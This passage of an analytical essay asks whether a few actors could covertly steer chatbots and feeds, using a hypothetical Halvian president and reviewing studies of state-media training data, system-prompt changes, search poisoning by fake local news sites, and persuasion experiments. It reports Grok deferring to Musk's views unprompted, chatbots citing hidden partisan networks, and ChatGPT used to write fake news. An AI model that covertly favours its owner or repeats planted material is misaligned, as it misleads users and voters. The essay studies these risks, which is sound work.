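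*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may arrive gradually and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues already expected a gradual process, and their main concern is whether people can still reverse it later. If a tax office automated its decisions within a few years and no longer had anyone who knew how to make them, that would be evidence against both slow adoption and easy reversal.

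## How far a few actors already shape what AI systems and feeds say

Halvia's president needs access to the channels. Someone can influence what a real chatbot says through the text it learns from, the tuning and instructions its developer adds, or the web pages it reads while it answers. Anybody can publish a web page, but changing a model's tuning requires access to the company that made it.

### The text that models learn from

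A government can influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company, because the model may learn from text that the government controls. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this already happens. Five of its six studies concern China, where researchers can trace the government's wording. The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

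They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the state's wording.

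AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for traces of the state articles. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. This suggests that the models' training data included the state's text, but not that the text changed their answers.

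To test that, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, a small open model originally trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

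This is causal evidence, since the researchers controlled what each version was trained on. It applies less directly to commercial models, whose developers mix such articles with far more text in ways they do not disclose.

Commercial models behave as the theory predicts. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then showed nine assistants the answers in unlabelled pairs, with both answers in the same language. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions had nothing to do with China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The gap also appeared with questions that real users asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

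These experiments show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media cause the difference. People who write in Chinese might describe China more warmly than people who write in English even if nobody scripted the news.

The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it was free, their answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more favourable in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. In a straight-line fit, press freedom would account for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89 squared). Good Authority's *State media control impacts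 the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in GPT-5.5.

Even a correlation this strong could have other explanations. For example, newspapers in free countries compete for readers, which can encourage negative coverage of politicians. The causal argument therefore depends mainly on the Llama experiment and the traces of state text in commercial models. The comparison of countries suggests the effect isn't unique to China.

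Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. But a government that already controls its press gets this influence over foreign chatbots without spending more. In Besley and Prat's model, a politician has to pay every outlet separately, but a Halvian president who had captured the local newspapers would not need to pay a chatbot's developer as well. Users would see no sign that the government had shaped the chatbot's answers.

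### Why small languages are more exposed

In a language with few web pages, one state's media can make up much of the text a model is trained on. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, another open collection of training text. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, these outlets supply 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl, or periodic copy of the web. They supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and in both languages more than half of the state media pages come from outlets under state control.

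In Chinese the figure is 0.2%, well below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use 2025 judgements about who controls each outlet for every year, but judgements from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the sharp jump after 2024 mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers.

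Suppose a crawl of Halvian news contains 100,000 pages from the state broadcaster and 150,000 from independent newspapers, so the broadcaster's share is 40%. The newspapers then block crawlers to stop AI companies from using their work for free, and only 10,000 of their pages remain. The broadcaster's share rises to 91%, although it hasn't published anything new.

### Tuning and instructions

Developers and operators can steer a model much more directly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. It did not name the person, but promised to publish the prompts and tighten its checks. Waight and colleagues cite this as a case of a developer acknowledging that a change had steered its chatbot towards a political topic.

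Two months later, a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion on a contested subject such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the system prompt to discourage this.

If xAI's explanation is right, Grok deferred to its owner without anyone telling it to. The effect resembles a secret loyalty, although nobody had to plan one. The case also shows that a developer may not know in advance whose interests its model will favour.

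Neither case shows that Musk can make Grok agree with him on everything. Grok's answer about the shooting in Minneapolis, which Matthews describes, annoyed many conservatives. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that seven chatbots tested with political quizzes generally did not change in response to Washington politics, with Grok the one notable exception. A quiz can detect a change in the positions a model states, but it could easily miss a chatbot that began every answer about a referendum with the government's best argument.

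*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The paper distinguishes this from bias that a model picks up from society through its training data, because here a government has ordered companies to leave information out. Users may not notice the omission when a model gives a fluent answer without those facts instead of openly refusing.

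Messing compared nine current models by having another model judge pairs of their answers. He combined the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength so that

probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's = a / (a + b)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B a strength of 1, the judge should find A's answer more favourable three times out of four. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Messing's spot checks also found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in DeepSeek's English answers.

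The ranking does not show how much of this comes from the law. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' judgements of political figures vary with the developer's region, and gives several possible reasons. A company's location affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. Outsiders can rarely separate these influences because they can't see how the company built the model.

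The United States government has used its buying power instead. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts answers. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December. The order does not apply to what companies sell to the public, and suppliers can partly comply by disclosing system prompts or other documents.

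Disclosure of that kind would make hidden influence harder. But an order that defines neutrality partly by naming an ideology its author opposes could push companies towards the government's politics. A company that doesn't want to maintain separate models for officials and the public might make the same changes for everyone. The Brookings quizzes don't isolate the order's effect, so they can't show whether this has happened.

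### The pages that a chatbot reads

Web search lets outsiders influence a model's answers without changing the model. Li and colleagues tested this by asking a model 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. In some runs, the model first read state media from the country whose language the question was in. Its answers moved towards that country's claims, especially if the articles were in English, which many governments use to address foreign audiences.

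When a model was given articles from all the claimants, its answers became more consistent between languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns disputed land, so the clearer result is that answers became less consistent when a model was given articles from only one side. The four models, which include GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

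Individual candidates, as well as governments, can influence what chatbots say. Dustin Lloyd, who ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about his plans for small businesses. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign site, the chatbots connected his personal history to his policies, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This is ordinary campaigning as long as the chatbot tells people that the information came from Lloyd.

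One man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, an election site designed to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes October 2026 tests by the *Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

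A network of 37 websites that appeared before the November midterm elections fits the definition of hidden influence more closely. Its operator is unknown. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that all but one of the sites' addresses were registered within eight minutes. Ten posed as local newspapers, and each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. The "Kalamazoo Beacon" had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it put him first and cited the Beacon.

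NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and it cited the network in 19 of its answers, usually alongside other sources. When NPR also asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network every time. The network's sites explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers, and many of their articles used a question-and-answer format that chatbots tend to cite. NPR asked each question only once, so another test could give different numbers.

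Local races are easier to influence because little else has been written about them. Suppose a chatbot picks its sources at random from the relevant pages. The chance that at least one comes from a hidden network is

1 − (1 − s)^k

where *s* is the network's share of the pages and *k* is the number of sources the chatbot cites. If 40 pages discuss a Halvian council election and the network wrote ten of them, a chatbot that cites four sources has a 68% chance of using the network. If 10,000 pages discuss the referendum and the network wrote ten, the chance is 0.4%. Real chatbots do not choose at random, and the network designed its pages to do better than chance.

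### What NewsGuard's audit measured

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven chatbots on 12 partisan websites, six on each side of politics, that look like independent local news. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. In 7.7%, a partisan site was the only source the answer named. Only one of the 168 answers described a cited site as partisan.

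The percentages match 24 answers from each chatbot, which gives these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave so few answers that one more citation raises its score by about four percentage points, so the differences in the middle of the table mean little. According to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, NewsGuard also chose subjects that the partisan sites had recently covered. The audit therefore measures how often chatbots use these sites when the sites have covered the subject, and it doesn't show that half of all answers about the election relied on them.

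NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Straight Arrow's *This chatbot wants to be your newsfeed* reports that NewsGuard has also launched a news chatbot that cites only sources the company has vetted. Customers would be relying on one company's choice of sources. This commercial interest doesn't make the audit wrong, and NPR found the same weakness in ChatGPT using different questions and websites. But nobody had independently repeated the audit when it was published.

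A developer can do a lot to keep such sites out. In NPR's test, Google's Gemini never cited the network, though it refused to answer seven of the questions and pointed to outside sources instead. The network also didn't appear in Google's AI summaries or on the first page of its search results. Gemini's 41.7% in NewsGuard's audit shows that it doesn't keep out partisan sites in general. Still, the contrast with ChatGPT suggests that a few companies, through their choices about search, decide how much influence everyone else can have.

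### Known falsehoods are harder to spread

Chatbots do better against false claims from foreign governments. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's warning that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with falsehoods to influence chatbots. In a later experiment, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise.

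NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are evidence against the idea that anyone can make chatbots repeat whatever they like by flooding the web.

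AI tools may still repeat new falsehoods. In October 2026 a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

Fact-checking also does little to protect against slant in accurate statements. Everything the Kalamazoo Beacon published about McCann's policies could be true, and a chatbot that checked every sentence would still repeat the facts his supporters chose without saying who chose them.

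### Disagreements about neutrality

To detect a slant, somebody has to decide what a neutral answer would look like. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, about three to one. The gap could reflect bias, or it could reflect the number of articles available, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that treated every article equally would produce the same ratio.

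Treating every article equally would favor whichever side published the most, and AI has made it cheap to publish hundreds of articles. An alternative is to treat both sides equally, but then somebody would have to label every source by its politics, including sources that reject the label.

Omissions cause similar disputes. Fox News reports that conservatives complained about how chatbots covered old Reddit posts by Graham Platner, a Democrat from Maine. ChatGPT's first source was a local newspaper article behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription couldn't see what he had written. Claude cited an article in which he said one post was a joke, but it did not mention more recent controversies. Fact-checking can't settle whether these answers were slanted, because that depends on how much coverage the posts deserved.

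Combining different faults in one score hides these disputes. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an assessment of 12,542 answers from four chatbots and puts the chance of a materially flawed answer about the midterms at 90%. A flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Because the 90% combines these faults, it can't show on its own how often chatbots favour a party.

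### Who owns the channels

Chatbots are still a minor source of news for most Americans. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of adults said they often got news from chatbots and another 7% said they sometimes did. In a February 2026 survey cited by Novaknown, 13% said they got news from them. The questions may have differed, so the two figures are only a rough sign of growth. By comparison, about half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes.

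AI could influence more people than those who use it to look for news. Someone who asks it for help with a ballot paper, for example, may not think of the answer as news. Werdmuller cites a figure that 42% of American adults ask AI questions of some kind.

A few companies control several kinds of channel. Google runs both Gemini and the dominant search engine, and Musk's companies own both Grok and X. If a company's chatbot uses results from its search engine, a change to the search rankings can affect both, so a user who checks one against the other doesn't get an independent second opinion.

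Ownership of feeds and television news has also changed. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, keeps just under 20%. The venture is responsible for moderating content and retraining the feed algorithm on American users' data. David Ellison, the son of Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, runs Paramount, which owns CBS. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN.

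These deals make important news channels less independent of one another, which in Besley and Prat's terms makes *n* smaller. They are not evidence that any owner has steered what people see. American politicians' fear that the Chinese government might influence TikTok's feed under its previous ownership was also about what an owner could do.

To show that the new owners had steered TikTok, researchers would need to compare what similar users saw before and after the sale. Retraining the algorithm makes steering harder to prove, because it will change how some political posts rank even if nobody at the company intends that.

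## Whether a steered channel changes what people believe and do

Controlling a feed or a chatbot does little for Halvia's president unless it changes how its users think or vote. Researchers test for such changes by randomly assigning people different versions of a channel and later asking them all the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the version they received is the most likely cause of any difference in their answers.

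### Feeds

Early results suggested that feeds have little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes remained about the same as those of users who kept the usual feed.

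Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out a gap in that test. Switching an algorithm off shows what happens when people stop using it, but by then it may already have influenced them. The researchers therefore paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so the study could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

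Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those assigned to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithm were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the group past roughly 5% of the others. Party loyalty didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

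The difference probably comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Users who saw this material began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than without those weeks on the algorithm. A feed could therefore go on influencing people after its owner removed the slant.

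The result comes from the roughly 1,200 participants who were not already using the algorithm. Most participants were, so this group had chosen an unusual setting and may react differently from other users. The study did not measure votes, and it found a slant but did not show that anyone intended it. It took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and earlier research found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016.

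Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic feeling. The extension pushed the worst posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

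After a week, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than people with an unchanged feed, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these differences to about three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

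Almost three-quarters of the participants noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Northeastern Global News quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers: "basically you can't notice anything". Neither group used X measurably less, although the study was too small to detect a slight drop. This counts against the argument that customers would leave a slanted service, because most of these users noticed nothing that would give them a reason to leave.

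However, the treatment was drastic. It cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas the Halvian feed lowers the scores of No posts by a tenth. Making users angrier also does not necessarily change their minds about the length of a president's term.

### Chatbots that argue for a side

Conversations with chatbots have produced larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position. People rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

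The average effect was 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. Average agreement might rise from 45 to about 54, for example, but this doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

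These experiments also tested the fear that AI could steer people by tailoring its message to each of them. Tailoring added only about 0.4 points on average, so the Halvian chatbot would gain little persuasive power by giving the taxpayer and the shopkeeper different answers.

This kind of persuasion also doesn't require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would most change a person's mind, and used it to pick a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o. A governing elite would struggle to keep this method to itself, so the Halvian opposition could build a persuasive chatbot too. But the opposition would still have to persuade people to use it, while the president's allies own the chatbot people already consult.

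Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they paired 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Reports differ on how far Harris supporters moved towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. Smithsonian Magazine gives more than two points, while The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, gives 1.51.

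The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by about ten points. Americans may already have heard so much about Trump that a chatbot could add little. That would fit the sceptics' argument that settled opinions resist persuasion, and would also mean that a referendum on an unfamiliar question is easier to steer than an election between two famous people. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

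*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat the champions by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and no individual human did better than the AI's average.

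The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote almost 300 in under a second. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The same researchers measured behaviour in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. A donation of less than £1 costs little, so the result is better evidence about whether AI can prompt an action than about whether it can change a vote.

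In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who responded, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation can therefore still slightly affect opinions months later, but a president who needs votes would do better to reach people in the last week of a campaign.

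### Slants that nobody announces

Most of the chatbot experiments measure open persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. In the contest with the debaters, nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, but they could see that the partner was arguing for a position.

The Halvian chatbot differs from these in two ways, which have opposite effects on how persuasive it is. Its users have no warning, so they have no reason to discount what it tells them. But it also can't argue very hard. Answering a simple question about the referendum with 37 claims for the Yes side would reveal its slant, so it can't use the method that worked best, which was to make many claims. We therefore can't estimate the effect of a hidden slant from the results of open persuasion, and separate experiments are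 needed to measure it.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) describes two experiments with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants freely used a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no added slant. In one experiment they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics, and in the other they played a mayor who divides money between public services. In both, people who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, even when it was the opposite of their own party's. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

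The mayor task comes closest of these experiments to testing whether AI advisers could steer rulers. Its participants were members of the public with no staff, no budgeting experience and nothing at stake, so it is only a rough guide to how a finance minister would behave.

A writing assistant can change opinions with even less argument. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one answer. People who used it were about twice as likely to write a post that agreed with it, and in a survey afterwards their own views had moved the same way. Most didn't notice the assistant's slant.

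One explanation for why biased AI writing suggestions shift people's attitudes is that people begin to treat an argument as their own once they write it down. Another is that the suggestions remind them of points they would otherwise have forgotten. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested these explanations in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which had 2,582 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Some participants read similar suggestions as a plain list instead of receiving them while they wrote. The list had a weaker effect, so reminders can't explain the whole shift in attitudes.

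The same researchers warned some participants that the assistant was biased, either before or after they used it. The warnings did not reduce its influence. This is a problem for the disclosure test, although a general warning doesn't tell people who chose the slant or why. A Halvian who learned that the president's office had written the suggestions might react more strongly than one who read that AI can be biased. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a standard notice at the bottom of a chatbot's window would protect anyone.

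These studies show that a slant can change people's opinions without their noticing. They measured opinions soon after a single session, on subjects that many participants probably didn't care much about, and give no figure for any effect on votes.

### From an experiment to a vote

To get from an experiment to an election result, one has to multiply:

change in Yes vote = share opposed × share of them reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last until the vote

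Suppose 50.5% of Halvian voters intend to vote No, so the president needs half a percentage point of all voters to change sides. Lin and colleagues' experiments offer an estimate of how many people might switch. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that in the United States, one in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to the chatbot that supported him, and that the figure for Harris was one in 21. In Canada and Poland it was roughly one in ten, a researcher on the study told AFP (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

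The share reached can be estimated from a survey reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). One in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already seen election details in an AI summary of search results. The last term can be either the 14% that remained after most of a year or the third that remained after a month, assuming switched votes fade as fast as opinions do.

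| | Low | High | High, in the final days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters opposed | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Share of them reached | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those who switch | 2.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of switches that last | 14% | 34% | 100% |
| Change in the Yes vote | 0.04 points | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

The low estimate is less than a tenth of what the president needs. At the high estimate he would win the referendum, and he would win comfortably if the conversations took place in the final days. Real elections can be close enough for this to matter. In Poland's presidential run-off of June 2025, the winner had 50.9% of the vote, so the result would have changed if about 0.9% of voters had switched.

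All three columns assume that everyone reached has a full conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. If an ordinary answer with a hidden slant instead changes a tenth as many minds, the high estimate falls to 0.07 points and even the final-days estimate falls to 0.2, too little to change the presidential result. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the experiments with hidden slants didn't count switched votes, so they can't provide a better one. The claim that a steered chatbot could decide a close election therefore depends on a number that these studies didn't measure.

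The experiment on X's feed also doesn't show whether steering changes votes. It shifted several opinions by about five points over seven weeks but did not change party loyalty, and most Americans vote for the party they identify with. Voters can rely less on party habit in a referendum on a new question.

If 60% of Halvians opposed the longer term, the president would need to gain ten points. Even in the most favourable column, steering that many opponents would gain him only about a quarter of that. Steering of this kind could tip a close vote, but the evidence gives no reason to think it could quickly turn around a public that is firmly against something.

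### Rivals, repetition and silence

The calculation leaves out opposing persuasion. Participants in these experiments talked to one chatbot and then answered questions, whereas a Halvian voter also hears from the No campaign, her relatives and the newspapers. If a rival channel won back half a point, the high estimate would shrink to 0.2. Such competition may be part of why campaign advertising has so little effect in the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite. Hidden steering has an advantage over open campaigning because opponents don't know to respond to it.

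It also leaves out repetition, which could make the effect larger. If 36% of an effect remains after 30 days and it fades at a steady rate, 96.7% of it remains after one day. A slant that moved people by only 0.1 points a day would then build up to

0.1 / (1 − 0.967) ≈ 3 points

and stay there for as long as people used the channel. This assumes that the hundredth nudge works as well as the first. People may well stop responding to points they have heard before, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions that researchers still have to study.

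Television gives some idea of how years of exposure to a slanted channel can affect votes. Fox News, an American channel with a conservative slant, started in 1996, and for the first few years only some cable companies carried it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in similar towns that didn't. A shift of that size can matter in a close election such as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

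*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affects voting. People watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable box, and the numbers have little to do with local politics. Where the number led people to watch Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 points higher. Using a model, they estimate that without Fox the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate depends on many assumptions about who watches and why, but the growth is what one would expect if the influence of a slant adds up over time and the audience expands.

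Fox viewers know which channel they are watching, most know its politics, and some choose it for that reason, so Fox is not a case of hidden influence. Its results indicate how much long exposure can do, but not whether concealment would add to the effect. A national chatbot could reach people who would never watch a partisan channel, but many Americans watch Fox for hours a week, and few people spend that long asking a chatbot about politics.

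The experiments also can't measure the effect of leaving a subject out, because they present a subject and test whether people's opinion of it changes. Broockman and Kalla came closer to measuring this in an experiment during the 2020 campaign, when they paid some regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned about stories that Fox had largely left out, especially about the pandemic, and became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Trump did something wrong. Much of the change faded after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to their usual channel.

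Those viewers already had plenty of opinions, yet they still learned something from a month of different coverage. Halvians had no opinion of their tax bill that a slant could change, so an experiment measuring how they felt about it would have found no effect.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first American midterms in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements, up from about $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Analysts told KPBS that the advertisements had made no memorable difference.

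That is weak evidence in either direction. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and nobody compared similar places with and without them. Many of the videos were deliberately absurd. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate inside a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". A viewer from Dallas remembered thinking that such advertisements were clearly fake, but couldn't recall any details. Advertisements like these are open persuasion by a campaign, so even if they failed, Halvia's president would learn little from that about a chatbot that people trust.

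Fake accounts are closer to hidden influence because they conceal who is speaking. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states between the end of August and mid-October. It estimated that about one post in nine came from fake or coordinated accounts, according to UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. One account in Kansas published nearly 11,000 messages after first appearing in April.

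Hardly anyone read the fake accounts' posts. Cyabra found that real users' posts received 99.8% of views on X, and it had no evidence that the fake accounts changed any votes. The share reached in the formula above was close to zero, which makes the other terms irrelevant. Operators of fake accounts can post as much as they like, but the platform's owner decides how many people see the posts, so an owner who wanted to steer users would already have the audience that these accounts lacked.

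*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York. In these tests, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. Ahmed also reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of these outlets published the stories before OpenAI stopped the effort.

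Campaigns had also begun to talk to voters through chatbots. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these could give voters false information or make promises that the candidate doesn't endorse. Campaign chatbots make real politics a little more like the experiments, in which conversation persuaded people. But voters may not give a campaign's text messages the 14 minutes that the typical participant spent in the contest with the debaters.

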